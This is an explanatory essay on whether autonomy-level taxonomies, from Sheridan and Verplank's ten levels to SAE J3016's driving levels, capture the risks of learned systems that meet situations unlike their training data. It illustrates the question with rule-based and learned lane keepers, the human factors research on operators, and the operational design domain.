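# Do levels-of-autonomy taxonomies capture the risks of systems that generalize beyond their training?

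## What autonomy levels sort, and what generalizing beyond training means

Levels-of-autonomy taxonomies sort machines into ranked levels by how much of a task they perform without a person, from none of it to all of it. The engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up an early ten-level list for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents that companies build for themselves, traces later lists back to theirs. The car industry now uses six levels of driving automation, and researchers have proposed levels for medical robots, unmanned vehicles and AI agents.

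Autonomy levels are convenient in laws and contracts because they reduce a complicated machine to one number, which describes how work is divided between the machine and people. Many of the machines now assigned levels differ from the early ones in that developers fitted their behavior to data instead of writing the rules themselves. What these machines do in untested situations is partly unknown until it happens. Whether ranking them by human involvement tells us anything about their dangers depends on some distinctions that everyday usage blurs.

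### Automation, autonomy and levels

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, defines automation as the use of technology to perform tasks with reduced or no human involvement (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Automation comes in levels, as a robot vacuum cleaner shows. At a low level, the owner steers it with a remote control. At a middle level, the owner carries it into a room, and it cleans that room alone until the owner carries it to the next. At a high level, it cleans the whole apartment while the owner is out. The motor and brushes may be identical in all three cases, but the owner does less of the job as the level rises.

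Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers that used "autonomy" or a related word. In 238 of them, the word was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant roughly how little a human operator has to do while the robot is running. Only 18 meant the degree to which the robot's behavior is not specified before it starts. The two properties are different. A robot vacuum that follows a preprogrammed zigzag can run all day without its owner, even though its programmer specified every turn in advance.

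Mixing the meanings can also make research findings seem to conflict. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy led people to trust a robot more and another in which it led them to trust it less. They explain that one study apparently measured the absence of human intervention and the other measured the robot's cognitive abilities.

Level taxonomies almost always use the majority meaning, whichever of the two words is in the title. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and treats this as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's capability. On this view, a very capable system can have a low level of autonomy because its owner wants to approve each step, and a crude one can have the highest level because nobody supervises it.

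### Written rules and learned behavior

In fixed-rule automation, the machine responds to each input by following rules that people wrote. Learned systems are usually built today with deep learning, which Bengio and colleagues describe as learning to do a task from data instead of hand-written instructions. It uses a neural network, which passes an input, such as an image, through layers of simple connected units. When the network's output on a training example is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the early layers may respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces or objects, although no programmer described these features.

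Two hypothetical cars each have a system that steers to keep the car in its lane. These systems are simpler than a real product, which may well combine their designs.

The rule-based lane keeper searches each camera image for long bright stripes of a certain width. From the stripes it calculates the car's distance *e* from the middle of the lane and the angle *θ* between the car's heading and the road. It then sets the steering angle *δ* by a formula:

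δ = −(k₁e + k₂θ)

Engineers chose the two constants, k₁ and k₂. If the software finds no stripe for a full second, it sounds a chime and releases the wheel.

Developers built the learned lane keeper by recording thousands of hours of people driving and training a network to output, for each camera image, the steering angle δ that the human driver chose. The network computes δ = f(image), where *f* consists of millions of weights and contains no formula for stripes. An engineer can inspect every weight and still not know how the car will behave on a particular wet evening.

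The two systems have the same level. According to *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (Fernández Llorca, 2021), Level 1 in the car industry's standard covers a system that continuously controls either the steering or the speed, within the conditions its makers designed it for (its operational design domain), while the driver does the rest. The level does not depend on how the system works out the steering angle. The paper likewise notes that a car's level is the same whether it receives a radio signal that a traffic light is red or recognizes the color with a camera. The standard ignores such differences deliberately, and for some purposes this is sensible, because a driver needs to know which tasks remain, and that does not depend on how the system works internally.

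For safety, the important question is whether anyone can work out from a machine's rule, without trying it, what the machine will do in a new case. "Learned" does not mean "random", since the learned lane keeper gives the same output each time it receives the same image once its weights are fixed after training. "Learned" also differs from the minority meaning of autonomy that Kim and colleagues found. A vacuum that works out its own route by a written search procedure takes a path that nobody specified, but people wrote every rule it uses.

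### What happens outside the training data

Training examples and test examples are samples of the world, and the world in which people use the machine may differ from the one its developers sampled. The technical name for this is distribution shift. A distribution here is a description of how often each kind of situation occurs, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines the shift as any case in which the training distribution and the test distribution are unequal. The survey distinguishes several kinds, and a lane keeper can meet all of them:

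- Covariate shift changes the inputs and leaves the right answer to each input alone. Developers trained the system in a dry region and a customer drives it in snow.
- Label shift changes how often each answer is the right one. On a mountain pass, sharp turns are common that were rare on the highway.
- Concept shift changes the right answer itself. A yellow line that divides opposing traffic in the United States can mark a temporary lane through roadworks in Europe, so that the same picture calls for different steering.

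A short piece of arithmetic shows why good test results do not settle the matter. Call the training situations P and the situations in use Q. Write R̂ for the average error that developers measured on their finite sample from P, R(P) for the true average error over all of P, and R(Q) for the average error in use. Then, by adding and subtracting the same terms:

R(Q) = R̂ + [R(P) − R̂] + [R(Q) − R(P)]

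The first bracket is the effect of chance in which examples were sampled. Classical statistical theory bounds it, and it shrinks as developers collect more data of the same sort. The second bracket is the effect of the shift, which more data of the same sort does not change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, asks when low error in the training domain implies low error on a new distribution. It answers "never 'always'", because the inference needs some known relation between the situations already seen and those to come.

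In a made-up example, the learned lane keeper drifts out of its lane once every 10,000 kilometers on dry roads and once every 100 kilometers in snow. A driver who meets snow on 1 percent of the distance will see about two drifts per 10,000 kilometers. A driver who meets it on 20 percent will see about 21, even though the car, its software and its autonomy level are the same.

Snow also affects the rule-based lane keeper, since it covers the stripes. But its engineers can predict that when the system detects no stripe, it will sound a chime and return steering to the driver. They cannot foresee every failure, such as a bright tar seam that is the right width to pass the system's test for a stripe, which the car will follow without a chime. Afterward, however, they can find the line of code responsible and work out what else would pass the same test.

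Generalization beyond training is how a learned system behaves, well or badly, on inputs unlike those its developers trained and tested it on. It is the reason for building such systems. On a country road without painted lines, a rule-based lane keeper disengages within a second. A learned one may stay on course, because the grass verge and the curve of the hedge also correlated with how people steered in the training recordings. The same property is a hazard because the network produces a steering angle for any image, including one that resembles nothing in its training, and the wheel turns just as smoothly when the angle is wrong. The driver hears no warning chime unless the developers add a separate check.

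Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways that generalizing beyond training can go wrong. In an out-of-distribution failure, the system fails to do its intended job when the inputs, surroundings or tasks are new. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that fits the training data but carries over wrongly to new data. If the cars ahead in the recordings nearly always stayed in their lane, a network that had in effect learned to follow the car ahead would have scored as well as one that had learned to keep to the lane. But when the car ahead takes an exit, the first network would steer competently after it instead of keeping to the lane.

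How far a system's good behavior extends has to be tested, and each test covers only a narrow case. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies networks of the type behind today's language models on deliberately simple problems, in which the network must infer a linear relationship from examples in its input. It distinguishes new tasks that lie between those seen in training from tasks that are entirely new, and concludes that success on entirely new tasks depends on how they differ from the training tasks.

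### Foundation models and agents

Generalization is the main selling point of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks it was not specifically built for. Customers use these models in what Bengio and colleagues call open-ended domains, where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. Reviewing evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems matched experts on many standardized examinations but still had trouble with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. Models also presented false information as fact, so their failures could look like competent work.

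An AI agent is a system built on a foundation model that takes actions through tools, such as running code or browsing the web, to complete a task. Some definitions add that it does so with little or no human oversight, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, notes that most agents are not fully autonomous. Calling a system an agent therefore does not specify its level of autonomy. Errors do have more direct consequences in an agent than in a chatbot, because an agent can delete a file by mistake, whereas a chatbot's mistake has no such effect until someone acts on it.

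People can now also hand agents long tasks. A common measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the time humans need for software tasks that an AI solves with 50 percent probability (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). In March, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

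Task length matters because each step is another chance for the agent to meet something unfamiliar. If each step had an independent 1 percent chance of producing a situation unlike anything in training, the agent would meet at least one in about 10 percent of 10-step tasks and 95 percent of 300-step tasks. Real steps are not independent, and many unfamiliar situations are harmless. Still, an agent whose user checks only the finished result stays at the same autonomy level when the job grows from ten minutes to twenty hours, even though far more can happen before the user checks.

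### Three senses in which a level can capture a risk

A taxonomy can "capture" a risk in several senses. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm, so a taxonomy might capture either one. Regulation adds a third sense.

The class predicts the *frequency* of harm, per kilometer driven or per task attempted, among machines in comparable use. This requires harm rates to differ between classes and to be fairly similar within each class, since a class average is of little use if its members' rates differ a hundredfold.

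*Severity.* The class predicts how bad the harm is when it does occur.

The class triggers the duties that suit the ways the machine actually fails, whether tests, supervision, reporting or limits on use.

Claims about frequency, severity and duties need different kinds of evidence. Claims about frequency require accident counts and a measure of how much people used the machines, while claims about severity require records of what the accidents did. Claims about duties require a comparison between what a rule requires and what would have prevented or revealed the failure. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* makes a claim about duties when it ties higher autonomy levels to stricter governance controls. That claim could be sound even if highly autonomous agents caused harm less often than others, because a failure can continue for longer when nobody is watching.

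A scale can therefore succeed at guiding safeguards but fail at predicting accidents, or the reverse. Requiring every unattended vacuum to cut its own power when it overheats is a good rule, even though knowing that a vacuum runs unattended may not help predict how often it overheats. An insurer might find that one class of machine has twice as many accidents as another and set its premiums accordingly, without learning which test would reduce the accidents.

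The same distinctions apply to the two lane keepers. Level 1 is a fairly good guide to severity, because each system controls only the steering and a driver can take over, so the harm from a drift at a given speed should be about the same. It gives almost no information about frequency, which depends on the roads each car meets and how its system responds to them. The level rightly requires both drivers to keep watching the road, but it doesn't require anyone to test the learned system on roads unlike those in its recordings, or to repeat the tests after retraining, which may have changed its steering in places nobody thought to check.

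## Levels of automation in human factors research

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, devised levels of automation to describe how an operator and a computer could share a job. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the remote control of unmanned submersibles that carry sensors and mechanical arms. A fixed program could do the seabed tasks that were the same every time, but many tasks varied, and no machine of the 1970s could manage those alone. Sheridan and Verplank therefore proposed giving the computer short stretches of routine work and leaving planning and anything unexpected to a person at the surface.

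A program from the same MIT laboratory illustrates the computer's share of the work. To have a mechanical arm unscrew a nut, an operator entered the steps by pressing buttons. The arm gripped the nut, made half a turn and pulled. If the force sensor read more than 100 units, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm let go, went back and turned again. A lower reading meant the nut was free. People had written every branch, and if the nut never came loose, the arm kept turning until the operator stepped in.

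### The ten levels

Kaber and Endsley, in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (1997), explain that Sheridan and Verplank's list uses five verbs to specify whether the operator or the computer "gets" the possible actions, "selects" one, "approves" it, "starts" it and "tells" the other what happened.

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
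|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out a finished instruction | Works out the options, chooses one and hands it over |
| 2 | Helps by listing the options | Chooses one and starts it |
| 3 | Lists the options and recommends one | Follows the recommendation or picks another option, and starts it |
| 4 | Selects a single action | Decides whether to carry it out |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out once the person agrees | Approves or refuses |
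| 6 | Selects an action, announces it in good time, then carries it out | Stops it if necessary |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterward | Receives the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only on request | Asks, or does not |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Learns only what the computer passes on |
| 10 | Decides whether the job needs doing, does it if so, and decides whether to report | Has no assigned part |

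Different steps on the scale change different things. Up to Level 4, the computer takes over more and more of the thinking. Levels 5 and 6 concern consent. At Level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, and at Level 6 it acts unless the person objects. From Level 7 to Level 9 the computer does the same work, and only the reporting differs. The numbers therefore rank the levels without measuring the differences between them. The list does not show whether the step from 8 to 9 matters as much as the step from 5 to 6, where a person's silence begins to count as permission.

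### One number or four

A collision-warning display in a car is hard to place on this list. Suppose its radar measures a gap of 30 meters to the car ahead and a closing speed of 15 meters per second. The computer calculates that the cars will meet in two seconds and turns on a red light because that is below its limit of 2.5 seconds. The driver still decides what to do and does it, so the display belongs at Level 1, along with a car that has no radar. If the manufacturer replaces the light with the word "BRAKE", the computer has selected an action that the driver may or may not carry out, and the same car moves to Level 4.

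Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this by splitting the job into acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each of these four functions has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. On this model, the red-light display has a high level of automation for acquiring and analyzing information, and none for choosing an action or carrying it out. The word "BRAKE" raises the level for choosing an action. Automatic braking would also raise the level for carrying it out.

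The model describes the display much better, but its four numbers, one for each function, do not always give a ranking. System A is clearly more automated than system B if A scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. But a hospital monitor that diagnoses a patient and leaves the treatment to a doctor might score (3, 3, 0, 0), and a pump that delivers whatever dose a nurse types in might score (0, 0, 0, 2). Neither is more automated than the other unless someone first decides how much each function counts.

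Kaber and Endsley's ten-level list, which covers monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, has the same difficulty. At Level 7, the computer generates the options and the person selects one. At Level 8, the person again helps to generate the options, but the computer selects. Whether Level 8 is more automated than Level 7 depends on how much weight one gives to selecting.

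Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide what to automate and how far. Designers were to judge a design mainly by its effect on human performance and secondarily by the reliability of the automation. A designer who used the full model would therefore ask how often the machine goes wrong, but the answer would not change any of the four levels.

### What automation does to the operator

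Function allocation is the division of a job between person and machine. One early approach, which goes back to a 1951 list by the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues, gives each task to whichever does it better. Another automates whatever is technically possible or cheap to automate and leaves the rest to the operator. Parasuraman and colleagues objected to the second approach, in a passage quoted on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap (2013), because optimizing each subsystem does not usually optimize the whole system.

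*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong with automation. Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, described a designer who regards operators as unreliable and wants to remove them. The designer still leaves them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which are an arbitrary collection of the hardest ones. Operators also have to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

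Taking over from an automatic controller requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced process operator changes a plant's output with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After months of watching the controller, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. Yet operators have to take over only when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also lack a current picture of the process. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, which an operator taking over in an emergency has no time to do.

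Monitoring an automated process is also hard. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where little happened. Requiring operators to write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Plants can use an alarm instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators also do not always accept the monitoring role. At one automated plant that Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift to stop operators from switching the process back to manual.

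Kaber and Endsley call this situation out-of-the-loop performance and list four harms: operators miss changes they should have acted on, trust the computer too much, lose their grasp of what the system is doing, and lose manual skill. The third is a loss of situation awareness, which their experiments measured by how well a person perceived the state of a system, understood it, and predicted what it would do next.

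Two airliner accidents illustrate the harms. When an engine on a Boeing 747 gradually failed over the Pacific, the autopilot compensated, and the pilot did not know about the failure until the autopilot could no longer correct for it. The jet fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In Detroit in 1987, the crew of an MD-80 relied on an automatic system to warn them if the flaps and slats were not set for takeoff. The system failed, nobody had checked the settings by hand, and only one person on board survived the crash.

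Levels of automation were supposed to help designers avoid this. Kaber and Endsley hoped that some intermediate level would keep the operator involved enough to stay alert while still providing most of the computer's benefit.

### Evidence for a trade-off

In one of Kaber and Endsley's experiments, 30 students cleared colored boxes from a screen before the boxes reached a deadline at the center. The computer helped to different degrees, following the ten levels in their list, and in some trials it gave the students full control three times, for a minute each. The students cleared considerably more boxes when the computer carried out their choices than when they did everything by hand. They cleared fewer when they drew up strategies jointly with the computer than when they drew them up alone. Whether the person or the computer selected among the strategies made no significant difference. The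 result therefore depended on which function the computer shared, and a middle level of automation was not good or bad in itself.

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments of this general kind in a meta-analysis in 2014. They expected a trade-off, in which more automation helps while everything works and hurts when it fails, and nicknamed it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall farther. Since the experiments had measured such different things, the team reduced each one to rankings and compared them by Kendall's tau. This statistic takes every pair of conditions and asks whether the more automated one also had the higher score:

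τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is +1 if the score always rises with more automation and −1 if it always falls. An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare, so if the score rises with automation in two pairs and falls in one, τ is +0.33.

The averages were what the team expected. τ was +0.51 for routine performance across 16 experiments, and −0.34 across nine for performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand. It was −0.29 for situation awareness across 11 experiments, although four of those found no effect and two found that awareness improved. These figures are based on rankings, which show only the direction of an effect, so they don't measure how much worse people performed.

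The pattern looked stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analyzed information with automation that also helped choose or carry out an action. In these experiments, τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The team concluded that people who still choose the action themselves understand the situation better. This is perhaps the most useful finding for a designer, because it identifies one boundary to be careful about instead of recommending a vague middle level. But the team's figures for individual experiments suggest that the −0.90 comes from only two of the six.

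Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic plant simulators, doubt that the trade-off applies to such work. They point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that 14 of the 18 experiments used students, mostly on laboratory tasks. The results of the other four conflict. Airline pilots in a full simulator did better with more automation. Air traffic controllers showed no effect on any of six measures, and active-duty military personnel showed none on either of two. In the fourth experiment, military personnel without expertise in the task did worse at routine work as automation increased.

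Jamieson and Skraaning also tested licensed nuclear plant operators on complex scenarios in a full-scale control room simulator, using four levels of procedure automation. The level of automation had no effect on routine performance or workload. Higher automation had a large positive effect on situation awareness, the opposite of what the trade-off predicts.

These results are a good reason not to apply the student findings to a power station, but they are weaker evidence that no trade-off exists there. The trade-off predicts harm after the automation fails, and only the experiment with air traffic controllers, one of the five, measured how people performed at that point. The nuclear experiment contradicts the predicted gain in routine work and the predicted loss of awareness, but it did not measure recovery. Research on partly automated cars has also been inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025),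 in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, conducted a meta-analysis because some studies had found a marked increase in glances away from the road while others had not.

### The 2018 exchange

Jamieson and Skraaning's article appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, the issue opened with a critique by David Kaber of North Carolina State University, who had worked on levels of automation for two decades and went back to Sheridan and Verplank's original definitions.

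Kaber complained that experiments on levels gave inconsistent results and that models based on how people process information might not describe operators in complex systems. If nobody could connect descriptions of levels to observed performance, those descriptions would have "little import in terms of systems design", in a phrase that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. Kaber still wanted to keep levels and make them more detailed, because they were handy and researchers had nothing better to offer designers. The car industry's adoption of a level standard also suggested to Kaber that people found them useful.

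Jamieson and Skraaning accepted most of the criticism but rejected the proposed remedy of more detailed levels. Such levels would need far more data on human performance, and the researcher Harold Price had predicted in 1985 that data on that scale would probably never exist. They suspected that the concept of levels was itself faulty, in which case refining it would not help. They did not think the lack of a replacement justified continuing to use a model that predicts badly.

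They also reported that some users had given up on levels. Several airlines wrote policies that defined levels of cockpit automation as a simple hierarchy, then dropped them after some experience. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, so the combinations have no single order from less to more automation. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone present found the concept useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes. The society's own encyclopedia, PetroWiki, nonetheless describes Sheridan and Verplank's list as the most comprehensive one.

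Wickens (2017) defended the idea in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, arguing that the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns if researchers simplified it in some respects and elaborated it in others. Mica Endsley's position is clear from the title of her reply, "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design", which appears on the publication list of SA Technologies. That claim is hard to dispute, since anyone who builds an automatic system has to decide what the operator will do. It is less clear whether the level predicts how well the operator will do it, and Endsley's own earlier work fits the trade-off model poorly. In her experiment with Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness tended to rise with automation (τ = +0.60), and performance after a failure hardly varied with it (τ = +0.03).

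*Unsafe At Any Level* (Canellas and Haga, 2020), a critique of the use of levels of automation for cars, quotes Sheridan as writing that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". By 2020, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended that the military stop relying on levels.

Neither side in this exchange argued that levels predict operators' performance well in complex work. They disagreed about whether better levels could. This is a discouraging start for anyone who wants to use a level to judge risk, because these scales were built to explain how people perform alongside machines.

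### The two lane keepers

One of the two hypothetical lane keepers steers by a written formula and the other by a trained network. Level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's list is the best fit for both, since each steers without asking and the driver feels the wheel move. The level specifies that the computer decides, but not how it decides or on which roads its decisions are good.

All five verbs describe what happens while the machine is running. The difference between the lane keepers arose earlier, when people built them, so a list of who selects and who approves cannot show it.

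The four-function model comes closer. In the rule-based lane keeper, one piece of software finds the lane and another chooses the steering angle. The learned lane keeper does both in one computation. Its developers can still give it the same levels as the rule-based one, including high levels for analyzing and choosing, but the network has no boundary between those two functions. The rule-based car could show the driver where it had detected lane lines, and a driver who saw them drawn across the hood of a parked truck would know to take the wheel. The learned car has no such intermediate result to show unless its developers train it to produce one.

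Bainbridge's argument also depends on this difference. She assumed that a computer's decisions could be fully specified, and pointed out that the computer would then make them faster, and using more information, than a person could check. Where an operator must check the details, she proposed having the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. Engineers can do that with a formula, but a trained network may have no method that a person could follow at any speed. She also wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which the rule-based lane keeper usually does but the learned one usually does not.

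A simple formula separates what the level research covers from what it leaves out. Let *f* be the number of times per kilometer that the machine does the wrong thing, *r* the share of those errors that the person catches in time, and *s* the average harm from an error that gets through. Then:

expected harm per kilometer = f × (1 − r) × s

Human factors research on levels is mostly about *r*, which strongly affects expected harm. If drivers catch 95 percent of errors at one level and 80 percent at another, the share that gets through rises from 5 to 20 percent and the expected harm is four times as high. This applies equally to learned systems, and on an unfamiliar road the driver may be the only safeguard. But *f* depends on how the machine behaves on roads it was not trained for, which none of these scales includes.

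Even the evidence on *r* may not transfer. The meta-analysis defined performance after a failure as performance after a complete breakdown, when the automation stopped and people had to do the task themselves. A network on an unfamiliar road usually keeps steering, so the driver first has to notice that something is wrong. Some of the 18 experiments included automation that gave bad advice, and the meta-analysis counted people's failure to spot it as a loss of situation awareness. Results were more divided on situation awareness than on any other measure.

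## The six levels of driving automation

The car industry has its own scale of levels, J3016, which unlike the human factors lists also covers the conditions in which a machine is supposed to work. SAE International, an engineering association, first published it in January 2014. Its committee took most of the scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level for cars that can drive anywhere. J3016 is voluntary, but Fernández Llorca considers it a de facto standard because more and more legal frameworks apply it.

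### The parts of driving

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases the levels on a few definitions. The *dynamic driving task* is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning maneuvers such as overtaking, and signaling. It does not include deciding where to go or when to leave.

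*Object and event detection and response* means watching the vehicle's surroundings and responding to them. It includes noticing something near the curb, recognizing it as a child, preparing to brake, and braking.

*Fallback* is the response when the system fails or the car leaves the conditions the system was built for. Either a person takes over, or the system brings the car to a stable stop (a "minimal risk condition" in J3016), for example on the shoulder with the hazard lights on.

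The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. One of the standard's examples is a feature that drives only on freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good and there is no construction.

Only a system that does part of the driving task continuously counts as driving automation. Automatic emergency braking acts only for a moment, so a car with no other such feature stays at Level 0. So does a car with ordinary cruise control, which holds a speed without responding to traffic. Lane centering is Level 1, but lane keeping assistance, which steers only when the car is about to drift out of its lane, does not raise a car above Level 0. Product names don't reliably show this difference. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a review of driving taxonomies, lists lane keeping assistance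 as Level 1 because it uses the name for a system that keeps the car centered.

### Four questions, six levels

A driving feature's level depends on who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and whether the feature works only in limited conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
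| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | Person, when alerted | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The biggest change for the person in the driver's seat comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly, even though the car is steering and braking. At Level 3, the person may look away but must respond to an alert. SAE International compares the alert to a fire alarm, which people notice without monitoring it. The person must also react to an obvious breakdown, such as a burst tire, but doesn't have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a side mirror.

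After a Level 3 system signals for help, it should keep driving for at least several seconds. At 100 kilometers per hour, a car covers about 140 meters in five seconds. A Level 4 system must operate without help, so the person can sleep. Fernández Llorca observes that the system assists the driver at Levels 1 and 2, while the driver assists the system at Level 3.

A Level 5 car must be able to drive itself wherever a typically skilled person could reasonably drive in its region of the world. It does not have to finish every trip, and may pull over in a white-out snowstorm.

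The 2021 edition explicitly states that the level numbers do not rank difficulty. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs far more capable technology. Anyone who used the level alone to estimate how many unfamiliar situations a system will meet would wrongly rank the shuttle above the Level 3 feature.

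The 2021 edition of J3016, which SAE International wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), clarified the boundary between Levels 3 and 4, according to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). The current edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), came out in September 2026. It keeps all six levels but changes their short descriptions. Level 2, formerly "partial driving automation", is now described as driver support for steering and speed, "with continual driver supervision necessary". According to the scope statement, J3016 "is not a safety standard".

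### Levels come from intent

In the 2021 edition, levels are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, because no set of tests could establish the level conclusively. The 2026 edition also bases each party's role on the design, not necessarily on how anyone performs.

Nobody can tell from the way a car drives whether the person inside is supposed to be supervising it. Suppose one manufacturer sells a highway system with instructions to supervise it at all times, and another sells the same software as needing no supervision. The first system is Level 2 and the second is Level 4, although both cars make the same mistakes on the same roads.

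Bad performance does not change a feature's level. In SAE International's example, a Level 5 feature that meets a road it cannot handle remains Level 5. A Level 3 user who falls asleep still officially counts as the person ready to take over. A prototype designed for Level 4 is a Level 4 vehicle during road tests, even if a test driver has to keep correcting it.

The level depends on how the manufacturer intends to divide the work between the driver and the system. For a learned system, the most important evidence is the record of how the network behaves in unfamiliar situations, but nothing in that record has to affect the level. Even after retraining, the level stays the same as long as the manufacturer still intends the same division of work.

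The standard also allows one vehicle to have features at several levels. Its example is a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, all of which may use much of the same hardware and software. Calling it "a Level 3 car" is therefore imprecise, because the level depends on which feature is switched on. On one commute, the same person might drive to the freeway, be on standby to take over in the traffic jam, and have no driving role in the parking garage.

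This makes it harder to compare accident rates by level. An investigator has to know which feature was on when the car crashed, and a researcher needs the distance driven with each feature. If all four features use one network to recognize pedestrians, and that network fails to recognize some of them, the flaw is present at all four levels. The harm it causes depends on the car's speed and on whether anyone is watching the road.

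### How far the operational design domain reaches

The ODD is the closest thing in any levels framework to a limit on generalization. The levels mostly describe whether a person is there to catch the machine's errors, while the ODD can reduce the number of errors by keeping the machine out of conditions it handles badly. *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (Warg, Thorsén and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers regard the ODD as a key concept for arguing that a system is safe, although J3016 does not discuss that use explicitly.

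SAE International acknowledges that a feature's level is independent of its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed to work in, and that both are needed to describe any feature at Levels 1 to 4 accurately. Level 3 and 4 systems must enforce their own limits. If such a system is designed only for dry roads, it should not engage in the rain, and if rain begins during the trip, it should hand over control or stop the vehicle. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver decides whether the conditions are suitable.

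Manufacturers define the operational design domain (ODD) in everyday terms, such as road type, weather, speed, time of day and lane markings. This makes it easy to explain in an owner's manual and fairly easy to check while driving. But a learned system's competence depends on its training data, and the limits of that data need not match these categories.

The mismatch is easier to see with a little notation. Let *x* be a complete scene as the cameras record it, and let *v(x)* be the short list of values that the ODD uses:

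v(x) = (freeway, dry, daylight, 80 km/h)

The system may drive whenever *v(x)* is on the permitted list. If two scenes have the same values, the ODD permits both or forbids both. But the network's steering and braking depend on everything in *x*, so it may handle one scene well and the other badly. To exclude the bad scene using only these values, the manufacturer would have to give up all dry, daytime freeway driving at that speed. The manufacturer could instead add a condition to the list, but only if someone had already thought of the problem.

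Suppose a car with a learned driving system is following a milk tanker on a dry freeway at noon. The tanker's polished steel back reflects the road behind it, including the lane lines and the car itself. The road, weather, light and speed are all within the system's operational design domain (ODD). But the training recordings contain no mirror-finished vehicles at close range, and the network may classify the reflection as open road. Since the driving conditions are still within the ODD, nothing in the ODD would trigger an alert.

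Ordinary testing could easily miss this. If a car gets this close to such a tanker on average once every 5 million kilometers, a test program of 1 million kilometers has about an 82 percent chance of including no such encounters. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive 15,000 kilometers a year would have about 30 in its first year.

J3016 also gives an example of a car that runs into trouble inside its ODD. A Level 4 vehicle comes to unannounced roadworks and cannot get past, so it contacts a remote assistant, who gives it a new path. The standard does not connect this to training data. The example ends well because the car detects that it is stuck, whereas the car behind the tanker may not detect that it is in trouble.

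An ODD can also be narrower than the training data. A manufacturer may have plenty of recordings from Canada and still restrict the car to the United States for legal reasons. J3016 notes that ODD limits sometimes reflect revenue or risk management rather than technology.

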